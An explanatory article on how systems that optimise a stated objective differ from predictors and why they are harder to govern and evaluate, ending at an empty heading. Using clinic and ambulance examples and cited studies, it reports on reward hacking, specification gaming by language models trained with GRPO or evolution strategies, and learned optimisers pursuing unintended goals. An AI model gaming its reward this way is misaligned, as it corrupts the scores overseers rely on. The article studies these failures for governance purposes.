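# Governance risks of systems that optimise a stated objective rather than predict outcomes

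## What is the difference between predicting an outcome and optimising an objective?

Organisations use some automated systems to produce estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default or the demand for electricity tomorrow. They use others to choose what to do, such as how to schedule staff, route deliveries, set prices or write software. Designers of the second kind write down a goal as a measurable score, and the system searches for the action, plan or design with the highest score, or the lowest if the score measures something unwanted.

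Systems that optimise a score pose a distinct governance problem because the score simplifies what people want, and a system can often raise it in ways those people would reject. Overseers therefore have to judge the score as well as the system.

### A clinic with 20 slots

A clinic might have 20 appointment slots a day and patients who each have a 10% chance of not coming. A *predictive system* estimates that chance. The clinic can check the estimates against attendance over the following months. They were good if about one in ten of the patients given a 10% estimate did not come. The estimates do not determine how many patients the clinic should book.

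An *optimising system* settles that question. It picks a number of bookings because that number scores well on an *objective*, the measurable score that the system's builders want it to raise or lower. The managers might choose the number of filled slots as the objective. Their *intended goal*, which is what they want to happen whether or not the objective captures it, is wider. They want to treat as many patients as the staff can manage and send hardly anyone home. The number of filled slots is a *proxy* for that goal, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The system's booking rule is a *policy* in the technical sense, a rule that assigns an action to each situation, such as booking 30 patients whenever there are 20 slots and a 10% no-show rate.

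Simple arithmetic shows why a system might arrive at 30. The figures below assume that each patient's attendance is independent of everyone else's.

| Patients booked | Expected arrivals | Expected filled slots | Expected patients turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.0 | 18.00 | 0 |
| 22 | 19.8 | 19.36 | 0.44 |
| 25 | 22.5 | 19.95 | 2.55 |
| 30 | 27.0 | 20.00 | 7.00 |

The prediction is accurate in every row, but an extra booking never lowers the expected number of filled slots, so this objective sets no limit on bookings. At 30 bookings, a slot stays empty on about one day in ten thousand. Going from 25 bookings to 30 fills only a twentieth of a slot more on average and sends four or five more people home.

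If the managers rewrite the objective so that each patient turned away cancels out one filled slot, the best number of bookings drops to 22, even though the 10% estimate has not changed. Clinics tend to have a double aim like this. *Predicting Patient No-Shows in Community Health Clinics* (2023) describes the usual purpose of overbooking as seeing as many patients as possible in a day while limiting the chance that several arrive for the same slot. An objective that includes only the first half of that aim leads to the 30 bookings.

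### The OECD's classification

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes policy standards, makes a similar distinction. Its *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) sorts the work of AI systems into seven tasks: recognition, event detection, forecasting, personalisation, interaction support, goal-driven optimisation, and reasoning with knowledge structures. Forecasting uses past and existing behaviour to predict future outcomes. Goal-driven optimisation finds the best solution to a problem for "a cost function or predefined goal". Examples include game playing, logistics and bidding in real-time auctions.

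In its framework, the OECD warns that goal-driven optimisation systems "may drift away from intended behaviour" when people have defined the goal imperfectly, which it treats as a question of robustness. It adds that these systems may require a human who approves each action or can veto it. The warning is sound, though "drift" is a mild word for the clinic's case, because the objective favoured thirty bookings from the first day.

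The categories overlap in practice. The OECD's table lists "optimising activities" among its examples of forecasting. One system can also perform several tasks. An OECD (2022) presentation of the framework places GPT-3, an early large language model, under goal-driven optimisation as well as interaction support, recognition, personalisation and reasoning.

A system's autonomy is separate from its task. The framework grades autonomy in four steps, from a system whose output people may use or ignore to one that acts with no human involvement. The clinic's optimiser could print "30" for a receptionist to consider, or send out the invitations itself. When the OECD asked people to classify seven example systems, the 151 who finished the survey answered fairly consistently about the task (78% on average) but much less so about the level of autonomy (56%). This is awkward for regulators because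 a bad objective does more damage when nobody checks the output before it is acted on. AI agents combine the two dimensions. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes them as systems that perceive and act on their environment, with some autonomy, to achieve specific goals.

### Training a predictor also minimises a score

Engineers also use optimisation when they build a predictor, which could make the distinction seem illusory. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard training method, which chooses the function that minimises the sum of squared differences between its predictions and the recorded outcomes, plus a penalty for functions whose predictions vary too much from one sample to another.

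Prediction and optimisation differ in what the finished system's outputs are for and whether they act on the world. A model that predicts missed appointments is trained to reduce the error between its estimates and the facts, and its output remains an estimate that the facts can contradict. An optimising system's output, such as "Book 30 patients", is an action rather than a claim that could be true or false, so people can judge it only by its consequences and whether they wanted them.

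Kleinberg and colleagues separate the two kinds of question with a pair of toy decisions. Someone who sees clouds must decide whether to carry an umbrella, and needs only a forecast of rain. Someone facing a drought must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, and needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Write X for the action, Y for the outcome and π for the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of a small change in the action is then

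dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X)

The first term is the direct effect of the action on the payoff. Its size depends on Y, so the decision-maker has to predict Y. An umbrella, for example, is worth more in heavy rain. The second term depends on how much the action changes the outcome, which is a causal question. This term is zero for umbrellas, because carrying one does not affect the weather, while for rain dances it is the first term that is zero.

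Overbooking looks like an umbrella problem, at least until patients who have been sent home stop turning up for later appointments. Even so, the clinic needs more than a good forecast. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the decision-maker already knows the payoff function, π. That assumption fails in the clinic, where the managers knew the no-show rate but wrote down the wrong π.

A prediction can still do harm once somebody acts on it. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, trace the path from a risk score to an outcome and find that the score has no direct effect. In a hospital, a model estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and patients above a threshold are labelled "high-risk". The label triggers a page to a nurse, whose response affects the patient. Someone chose the threshold and the response, so there is a policy even if no software searched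 for one. Accuracy alone therefore does not show that patients are better off, and *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* reaches the same conclusion about models that guide treatment.

### Optimised systems and optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, if it optimises for anything. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it runs no search. The person who looked through possible designs and picked that one was the optimiser. A neural network that labels images is generally like the bottle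 cap, because training has shaped it to make few errors, but in use it only maps a picture to a label.

A card taped to the clinic's reception desk might read "20 slots, 10% no-shows: book 30". A search produced that rule, but following it involves no further search. A scheduling program that compares thousands of timetables every morning does search, which makes it an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Both overbook because a search selected 30 for its high score, so the faulty objective matters in both cases. However, an inspector can read the whole card before anyone uses it, whereas the program may return a timetable that nobody has seen before whenever its inputs change.

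Hubinger and colleagues stress that whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, which behaviour alone does not reveal. In 2019 they also raised the possibility that training could produce a network that runs its own search, with an objective no programmer wrote, though researchers understood the conditions for this very poorly. For example, a system trained in mazes where every door happens to be red may learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and observers could not tell which until it met a maze with blue doors and other red objects. If training does produce such a network, the written objective accurately describes the training process but may misdescribe what the finished system pursues.

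### Products that combine the two

Many products contain both a predictor and an optimiser. NHS England's *NHS AI expansion to help tackle missed appointments and improve waiting times* (2024) announced that ten more hospital trusts would get Deep Medical's software, which predicts likely absences and also makes back-up bookings. Patients in England missed 8 million of 124.5 million outpatient appointments in a year, or 6.4%. NHS England credits a six-month pilot with a 30% fall in non-attendance and 1,910 additional patients seen. The announcement doesn't say how many patients arrived to find their slot taken, a figure worth asking for in light of the clinic example.

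In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) studied what can happen when predictions are used to optimise an objective. At the large specialty clinic they examined, Black patients were more likely than other patients to miss appointments. State-of-the-art scheduling methods use predictions of who will miss an appointment to minimise a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the provider's overtime and idle time. The resulting schedule puts the patients most likely to be absent in or just after overbooked slots, where those who do attend wait longest. On the clinic's data, Black patients waited about 30% longer than other patients.

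This system could have passed an audit of its predictor's accuracy. Samorani and colleagues fixed it by changing the objective, replacing the waiting time of all patients with that of the racial group that would wait longest. In tests on simulated and real data, this eliminated the gap and kept the schedules about as efficient. The race-blind alternatives they tried failed to achieve both efficiency and fairness.

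Training a language model can combine prediction and optimisation in a similar way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn a high predicted score, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. The objective is now a prediction of human approval, and the optimisation can exploit any error in that prediction.

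### Misspecification, gaming and proxy failure

*Misspecification* is a mismatch between the stated objective and the intended goal. Wang and colleagues give a precise test for it, which is whether the proxy ranks the options in a different order than people would. By number of filled slots, 30 bookings rank above 22, but the managers would rank them the other way round. A misspecified system can pass every check of whether it meets its specification. To find the fault, an overseer has to ask people what they wanted, which they may never have written down.

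*Gaming*, which researchers also call reward hacking or specification gaming, is scoring well by exploiting that mismatch. If the clinic's system could choose which patients to invite, it might fill the day with reliable attenders who need no treatment. The score is usually the figure that an operator watches and reports, so gaming corrupts the evidence an overseer would check first. Gaming can also happen after training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for exploiting faulty rewards during training, and examines how models exploit flaws in their instructions after release. Inspecting the training process alone could miss this later gaming.

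*Proxy failure* is the weakening of the link between a proxy and the intended goal once people use the proxy for selection or reward. In the standard example, used in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023), teachers teach to the test once scores become the target, and the scores become a worse measure of education. This undermines an overseer's evidence, because the data that justified the proxy predate any attempt to optimise it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows formally that a positive correlation between a measure and a target in past data does not establish that the policy which maximises the measure also maximises the target.

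According to the same analysis, some proxies remain reliable, depending on the measure, the available choices and the environment. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) summarises a strict standard that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022: a proxy is unhackable only if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. Suppose that sending a patient home is as bad as filling a slot is good. Filled slots then meet the standard if the clinic's system may book only 20, 21 or 22 patients, but not if it may also book 23.

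## Where do optimising systems sit among machine learning, evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning?

Engineers build optimising systems with several families of methods, and the choice of family affects who writes the objective, what feedback the system gets, what it can influence and what a reviewer can inspect. An ambulance service that wants to reach patients quickly could use any of the four methods below. The ambulance figures are invented.

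### Supervised learning

In supervised learning, engineers give a program labelled examples, each pairing an input with the right answer. For the ambulance service, an example could be one past hour, with the district, time and temperature as the input and the number of emergency calls as the label. The program adjusts its internal numbers to bring its estimates as close to the labels as possible.

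In the simplest case, machine learning fits a straight line, such as calls = m × temperature + b. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) describes this as an optimisation problem in which m and b can take any value. Under the squared-error measure that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, if the line gives six calls for an hour that had eight, that hour adds four to the total error.

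Laufer and colleagues point out that an engineer chooses the error measure, sometimes only because it is easy to compute with. Squared error penalises a forecast that is two calls too low as much as one that is two too high, although a missing ambulance is worse for patients than an idle crew. But the labels are past records that the program cannot change.

### Mathematical optimisation

Mathematical optimisation turns a forecast into a plan. A modeller writes down the available choices, an objective and a set of constraints. If the objective and constraints are all linear, meaning they only add up multiples of the choices, the problem is a *linear programme*.

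Suppose the service expects seven calls in a town and three in a village. Station A has six ambulances, which need 4 minutes to reach the town and 12 to reach the village. Station B has four, which need 10 and 15 minutes. Write a₁ and a₂ for the number of ambulances that A sends to the town and the village, and b₁ and b₂ for the number that B sends. The linear programme is:

Minimise 4a₁ + 12a₂ + 10b₁ + 15b₂ (total driving minutes)

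subject to:

- a₁ + a₂ ≤ 6 (ambulances at station A)
- b₁ + b₂ ≤ 4 (ambulances at station B)
- a₁ + b₁ = 7 (calls in the town)
- a₂ + b₂ = 3 (calls in the village)
- a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂ ≥ 0

The best plan sends all six of A's ambulances and one of B's to the town, and B's other three to the village, for a total of 79 minutes. Each village patient waits 15 minutes, although station A is only 12 minutes away. Serving the village from A would raise the total to 88 minutes, because more town patients would have to wait for B's ambulances.

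A manager who thinks nobody should wait more than 12 minutes can add the constraint b₂ = 0 and accept the extra nine minutes. Laufer and colleagues call this kind of rule a values-driven constraint. They argue that writing any objective involves value judgements. This objective counts a minute of waiting the same whoever waits.

A reviewer can read every line of this programme, but it is harder to spot what it leaves out, such as variation in driving times. Large problems can also take too long to solve exactly, so engineers simplify them or accept an approximate answer. Laufer and colleagues warn that, without a formal guarantee, the answer may be far from the best one without anyone knowing.

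### Evolutionary computation

Evolutionary computation needs only a way to score candidates. The ambulance service might have a simulator that replays last year's calls under any dispatch rule, such as "send the nearest free ambulance, but always keep two at station B". The search could then run as follows:

1. Start with a population of 100 different rules.
2. Run each rule in the simulator and record its *fitness*, for example the share of patients reached within eight minutes.
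3. Keep the 20 fittest rules and discard the rest.
4. Create 80 new rules by combining parts of two survivors (crossover) and making small random changes (mutation).
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the scores no longer rise.

The search needs only one number per rule, with no explanation of why a rule did badly, which makes it useful for objectives that are hard to optimise. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) notes that evolution strategies, one branch of evolutionary computation, can handle objectives that are noisy or that jump instead of changing smoothly.

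The eight-minute score jumps in this way, since a patient reached after nine minutes counts the same as one reached after forty. Abandoning every patient who cannot be reached in eight minutes therefore does not lower a rule's score, so the search does not select against rules that do this.

### Reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning program makes one decision after another and learns from the results. At each step it observes a *state* (where the ambulances are and who is waiting), takes an *action* (sending a particular ambulance) and receives a *reward*. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, presents the method as a framework for sequential decisions under uncertainty and with delayed consequences. The program adjusts its policy to raise the expected value of the discounted sum of rewards:

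G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get.

Suppose the reward is minus the number of minutes a patient waits. Sending the nearest ambulance reaches the current patient in 4 minutes but leaves the district without an ambulance, so the next patient waits 15. Sending one from further away means waits of 8 and 6 minutes. With γ = 0.9, the nearest ambulance scores −4 − 13.5 = −17.5 and the more distant one −8 − 5.4 = −13.4, so the program should send the more distant one. With γ = 0.1, the scores are −5.5 and −8.6, so it should send the nearest. The discount factor γ, which can look like a technical setting, therefore determines how much the next patient's wait counts.

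The program tries actions and makes those that led to higher returns more likely, without being given the right dispatch. Its actions also affect the data it learns from, because sending an ambulance north changes which calls that ambulance can answer next.

| Method | Who writes the objective | Feedback | What the system can influence | What a reviewer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | An engineer picks the error measure; records supply the answers | The error on each example | Nothing during training; later, whatever people do with the forecast | Accuracy on new data |
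| Mathematical optimisation | A modeller writes the cost and constraints | The cost of each plan, calculated from the formula | Where ambulances go, if staff follow the plan | The whole formula and the plan |
| Evolutionary computation | Whoever writes the fitness score | One score per candidate | Events in the simulator; real dispatches once staff adopt the winner | The score, the simulator and the winner, if it is readable |
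| Reinforcement learning | Whoever writes the reward and sets γ | A reward for each action tried | Later states, including its own future training data | The reward and the action logs; a neural network's policy is hard to read |

### Where the categories overlap

One system can fit two labels, because "supervised" and "reinforcement" describe the feedback a system learns from, while "evolutionary" describes how it searches. Sarkar and colleagues used evolution strategies both to pretrain language models, which is a prediction task, and to train systems on rewards. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) kept the reward function of a reinforcement-learning experiment but replaced the learning method with an evolutionary search, in which a language model performed the crossover and mutation on written strategies.

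A regulation that applied only to "reinforcement learning" would therefore miss a team that optimised the same faulty reward by evolution.

### How language models cross from prediction to optimisation

Developers train current language models in two main stages. According to Cognizant, a technology company whose AI lab works on evolution strategies, developers first train models such as GPT, Claude, LLaMA, DeepSeek and Qwen on massive amounts of general data, then fine-tune them, mainly with reinforcement learning.

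The first stage, *pretraining*, is prediction. The network takes part of a text, such as "the ambulance arrived at the", and estimates a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that actually came next in the text, which serves as the label, gets a higher probability.

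In the second stage, the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, write the objective as

F(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

where x is a task, y is the model's whole response including its reasoning, r is the grader's reward, θ stands for the weights, and E means the average over tasks and responses. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same task several times. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.

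If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the correct answers a score of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. It applies each answer's score to every token in that answer, so it also reinforces faulty reasoning that happened to end in the right result.

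After this stage the network still produces a probability for each possible next word, but these probabilities now form a policy shaped by what earned reward. They are no longer just estimates of what a person would have written, which a reviewer could check against real text. It is a separate question whether the model also searches internally for high scores, as an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense would.

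The rewards are proxies. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), checks on mathematics answers typically leave out the intermediate steps and can misread the final answer, while rewards for code rely on unit tests, which have basic limits. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a suggestive comparison from a tool-use benchmark, where DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for a sibling model tuned with reinforcement learning.

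### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is an evolutionary search over computer programs in which language models propose the variations. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person has to supply instructions for the task, some initial code and an evaluator that scores the generated code. For the ambulance service, the initial code might send the nearest vehicle, and the evaluator could be the simulator with its eight-minute score.

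*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a loop in which a language model "mutates" some of the better programs found so far and an evaluator serves as the fitness function. A traditional mutation is a random change, whereas a language model can rewrite a section of code in a way that is likely to make sense. The system runs and scores each new program, and a database selects which programs go into later prompts.

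The method works well where a computer can score the result reliably. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) adds commercial uses, including one that improved routing efficiency by 10.4% for FM Logistic.

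Writing the evaluator can be the slow part. Google DeepMind set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked for many months to discover hidden constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. An ambulance service might likewise learn that its simulator omits meal breaks only when the highest-scoring rule eliminates them.

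The evolutionary part of these systems may matter less than the name suggests. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that asking a language model for many independent attempts can often match evolutionary search while generating a fraction of the text. If so, a reviewer would learn more from examining the evaluator and the number of attempts than from examining the selection scheme.

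AlphaEvolve produces programs that people can read, which Google DeepMind considers an operational advantage over opaque solutions. Optimising a model's written instructions instead of its weights also produces a readable result. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) gave a prompt optimiser tasks with exploitable rewards and found that the resulting instructions described the exploits in plain language. Deleting those passages, which is easier than editing a network's weights, reduced the unwanted behaviour and kept the legitimate gains.

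### Evolution strategies for language models

Engineers can also apply evolutionary search to the weights themselves. Reinforcement learning usually has one model try different responses. Evolution strategies create many slightly different models and compare their scores. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, made this work on all the weights of models with billions of them. In each round, their algorithm makes 30 altered versions of the model by adding random noise to every weight, scores each version and updates the original:

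θ_new = θ_old + α × (1/N) × Σ Zₙεₙ

N is the number of versions, εₙ is the noise in version n, and α sets the size of the step. Zₙ is the number of standard deviations by which version n's reward is above or below the average. The model therefore moves towards changes that scored above average and away from those that scored below it.

On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, evolution strategies raised the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10.0% to 60.5%. The best reinforcement-learning result was 32.5%.

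Qiu and colleagues also tested GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and evolution strategies on a faulty objective. They fine-tuned a larger Qwen model with a reward for short answers that did not directly reward correct ones. GRPO sometimes gamed this reward by producing a few meaningless symbols when there was no penalty, or only a very weak one, for drifting from the original model. A stronger penalty prevented this. Evolution strategies earned similar rewards without any such penalty, and the researchers saw no gaming. However, *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, a forum post about the 2025 paper, reports a couple of cases under evolution strategies, though far fewer than under reinforcement learning.

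Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons why reinforcement learning may be more prone to gaming its reward than evolution strategies. Reinforcement learning makes a random choice at every token, which gives it many chances to find a symbol that earns a high reward. Evolution strategies favour regions where many neighbouring models score well, and the researchers think a model that games the reward usually lacks such neighbours.

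Commenters on the forum post doubted that this would hold in general, because evolution strategies estimate the direction in which expected reward rises, much as reinforcement learning does. The equations in Ba and colleagues partly support this objection. Both methods use the same reward, but evolution strategies optimise a version of it smoothed by noise. Smoothing protects against gaming only if small changes to the weights would break the exploit. Such changes may break an exploit such as a stray symbol, but a general habit of writing code to fit the tests could be much harder to break.

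Later studies have tested a related claim, that evolution strategies keep a model close to its original behaviour. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) used KL divergence to measure how far training shifted a model's output probabilities. On Countdown alone, evolution strategies shifted them less than GRPO did (0.21 against 0.38). When the researchers trained the model on several tasks in turn, however, training on mathematics shifted its answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 under evolution strategies and by 0.01 under GRPO. Over four tasks, its score on a general-knowledge test fell by 3.7 points under evolution strategies and rose by 0.8 under GRPO.

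Researchers disagree about the cause of such losses. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) attributes them to the size of the weight changes. Ba and colleagues attribute them to overfitting on small training sets and found that models largely kept their other abilities under suitable settings. Cognizant's *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026) presents a fix.

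Staying close to the original model would not prove that a method resists gaming. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows that distance from the original model is not enough to rank methods by their vulnerability to gaming, because the location of the scoring flaw also matters. In the experiment by Qiu and colleagues, GRPO with a slightly stronger penalty drifted further than evolution strategies did but produced no gaming.

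The evidence that evolution strategies produce less reward hacking therefore comes mainly from one reward with an obvious exploit. The forum post's author suggested testing this more directly by running the method in an environment built to study reward hacking.

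## Why is an optimising system harder to evaluate than a predictive one?

An optimising system is harder to evaluate because people have to compare what happened with what would have happened under a different choice, which nobody observes. They can evaluate a predictive system by comparing its estimates with what happened.

### How engineers check a predictor

Suppose a model estimates each patient's chance of missing a clinic appointment. Engineers train it on some past appointment records and test it on the rest. A model can do well on its training records by memorising them, so only the test records show how well it will do on new patients.

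The simplest check is to count errors. Say patients missed 100 of the 1,000 appointments, and the model flagged 80 as likely to be missed, of which 40 were. It wrongly flagged 40 appointments that patients attended and failed to flag 60 that they missed, so it was right about 900, or 90%. A model that flagged none would also have been right 90% of the time, so evaluators report the two kinds of error separately.

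*Calibration* is the match between estimated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, one in ten patients given a 10% estimate should miss their appointment. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because a model that gives every patient a 10% estimate is well calibrated at this clinic but doesn't help staff decide whom to remind.

The *Brier score* measures how close the individual estimates come to the outcomes. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for weather forecasts. The usual modern version, for events that either happen or don't, is

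BS = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where n is the number of cases, pᵢ is the estimated probability in case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

| Patient | Estimated chance of absence (p) | Outcome (y) | (p − y)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | Attended (0) | 0.01 |
| B | 0.3 | Attended (0) | 0.09 |
| C | 0.8 | Absent (1) | 0.04 |

The squared errors add up to 0.14, so the Brier score is 0.14 / 3, or about 0.047. Answering 50% for everyone would score 0.25.

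Brier worried about forecasters "playing the system", meaning that they would forecast whatever scored well instead of what they believed. His score removes the incentive. If the true probability of an event is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is smallest when p = q, so the honest forecast is also the best one.

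Because of the second term, a Brier score cannot be interpreted on its own. If every patient has a true risk of 10%, even perfect estimates score about 0.09. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, therefore warns against comparing scores across populations with different risks. He adds that a model can have a low Brier score and still be poorly calibrated.

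All these checks work only if the model's estimate doesn't affect the outcome. Patients normally attend or stay away regardless of the estimate, so the same 1,000 records can test any number of rival models. The exception is a prediction that changes its own outcome, for instance because staff phone everyone with a high estimate.

### What an optimiser's records leave out

Suppose the clinic now has a system that decides whether to remind each patient by text or by phone, and its objective is attendance. If a patient gets a text and stays away, the records don't show whether she would have come if the clinic had phoned. This unobserved outcome is called the *counterfactual*. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) gives the examples of online advertising, where a company learns nothing about the ads it did not show, and health care, where doctors see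 only the results of the treatments they gave.

Comparing the attendance of phoned and texted patients may not show whether phoning works. If receptionists phone the people they expect to forget, phoned patients could have worse attendance even though every call makes the patient more likely to attend.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used intensive-care records to train a program that chose doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. The program tended, dangerously, to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill. Doctors usually treat these patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the records linked aggressive treatment with death. The records held almost no cases of very ill patients going untreated, and the program scored that option as possibly better.

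An optimiser also changes the data that people later use to judge it. If the first few patients the clinic phones happen to stay away, the system might make 500 calls in the first month, 50 in the second and 5 in the third, so it stops collecting the evidence that could correct a bad start. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) notes that when a system adapts as it collects data, the records often overlap less and less with the policy that evaluators want to assess.

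Even complete records would not show whether the objective was a good one. If reminders raise attendance from 70% to 80%, the system has succeeded by its own measure, whether or not the extra visits made anyone healthier. Comparing systems with different objectives is harder still. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) trained several treatment policies on different rewards and found no direct way to rank them, because the standard methods estimate a policy's value under one fixed reward. Systems that predict the same event can be compared directly by checking their predictions against what happened.

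### Off-policy evaluation

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would perform from records of an old one. The basic method keeps only the records in which the old policy happened to do what the new policy would have done. It then gives each of them a weight, which is larger the less often the old policy made that choice. Dudík and colleagues write the estimate in a form equivalent to

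V = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × mᵢ / p(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of records, xᵢ describes the patient, aᵢ is the action the old policy took and rᵢ is the reward that followed. The term mᵢ is 1 if the new policy would have taken the same action and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the probability that the old policy would take that action for such a patient.

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 records. The old policy chose at random, texting patients 90% of the time and phoning them 10% of the time. The new policy always phones. About 100 records show a phone call, and each gets a weight of 1 / 0.1 = 10, so that together they stand in for all 1,000 patients. If 80 of those 100 patients attended, the estimated attendance rate under the new policy is 80 × 10 / 1,000, or 80%.

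If 630 of the 900 texted patients attended, or 70%, phoning looks ten points better. But the estimate for phoning is based on 100 people, and sampling error alone means the real gain could be anywhere from about 2 to 18 points. If the old policy had phoned only 1% of patients, about ten records would have a weight of 100 each, and one more missed appointment would move the estimate by ten points. Real data can be far more lopsided, and *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which examines this kind of evaluation for stroke treatment, cites imbalances between clinical actions of up to 6,400 to 1.

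Dudík and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a model that predicts the result of phoning each patient, then using the weighted records to correct its estimate. If the model predicts 75% attendance and the 100 phoned patients attend at a rate five points higher than predicted, the correction brings the estimate to 80%. They call this method *doubly robust* because it is right on average if either the predictive model or the old policy's probabilities are right. Its estimates usually vary less than those from reweighting alone.

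The longer the sequence of decisions, the fewer past records match a new policy throughout. If the old and new policies agree half the time at each step, they agree on all 13 steps in only one case in 8,192. In the sepsis study, patients stayed for an average of 13 four-hour intervals, with a treatment decision in each. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had been treated throughout as the learned policy recommended. Those patients also had unusually short stays, of about 15 hours instead of 52.

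One of the estimators Gottesman and colleagues tried ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all other policies. The only records that matched this policy came from patients who had received neither fluids nor blood-pressure drugs, and those patients had been less ill to begin with.

The same problem occurs outside sepsis. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* reports effective sample sizes of 3 out of 2,531 patients in one group and 8 out of 274 in another, and concludes that these are too small to judge the policy with reasonable certainty. Reviewers of an off-policy estimate should therefore ask how many records contribute substantially to it, because the size of the full dataset is a poor guide to that number.

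### When the old policy never tried the option

If the clinic has never phoned anyone, no record matches the new policy and the formula returns zero. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that the resulting error equals the reward the new policy would have earned from the untried actions. More records of the old policy do not reduce this error, because records of text messages contain no information about phone calls.

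The direction of the error depends on how the designers wrote the reward. With attendance scored as 1 and absence as 0, an untried action looks worthless. But if the ambulance service in the previous section used minus the patient's waiting time as its reward, zero would be the best possible score, and an untried dispatch would count as if the ambulance arrived instantly. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, rewards range from −1 to 0, and a learning program may pick a policy worth −0.7 over one worth −0.1, even with unlimited data, because the worse policy takes untried actions 60% of the time.

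When the records lack results for some actions, designers can forbid those actions, fill the gaps with predicted rewards, or allow only policies that rarely use those actions. The third approach worked particularly well in one set of experiments comparing all three. Forbidding untried actions is the safest in principle, but it prevents the system from discovering that an untried action, such as a phone call, works. Filling the gaps makes part of the evaluation a forecast that can't be checked against the records.

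The assumption made about treatments missing from the records can determine the result of an evaluation. As Gottesman and colleagues write, "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried." ICU-Sepsis is a benchmark that turns hospital records into a simulated intensive-care unit. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) tested two rules for treatments that the records do not cover. The default rule assumes that an untried treatment works as well as the average of the tried ones. Under this rule, a policy that picks treatments at random scores 0.780, almost the same as the clinicians' 0.782. When an untried treatment instead ends the episode, the random policy scores 0.008 and the clinicians 0.416. Neither rule is based on evidence about the missing treatments.

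### Trials, simulations and independent measures

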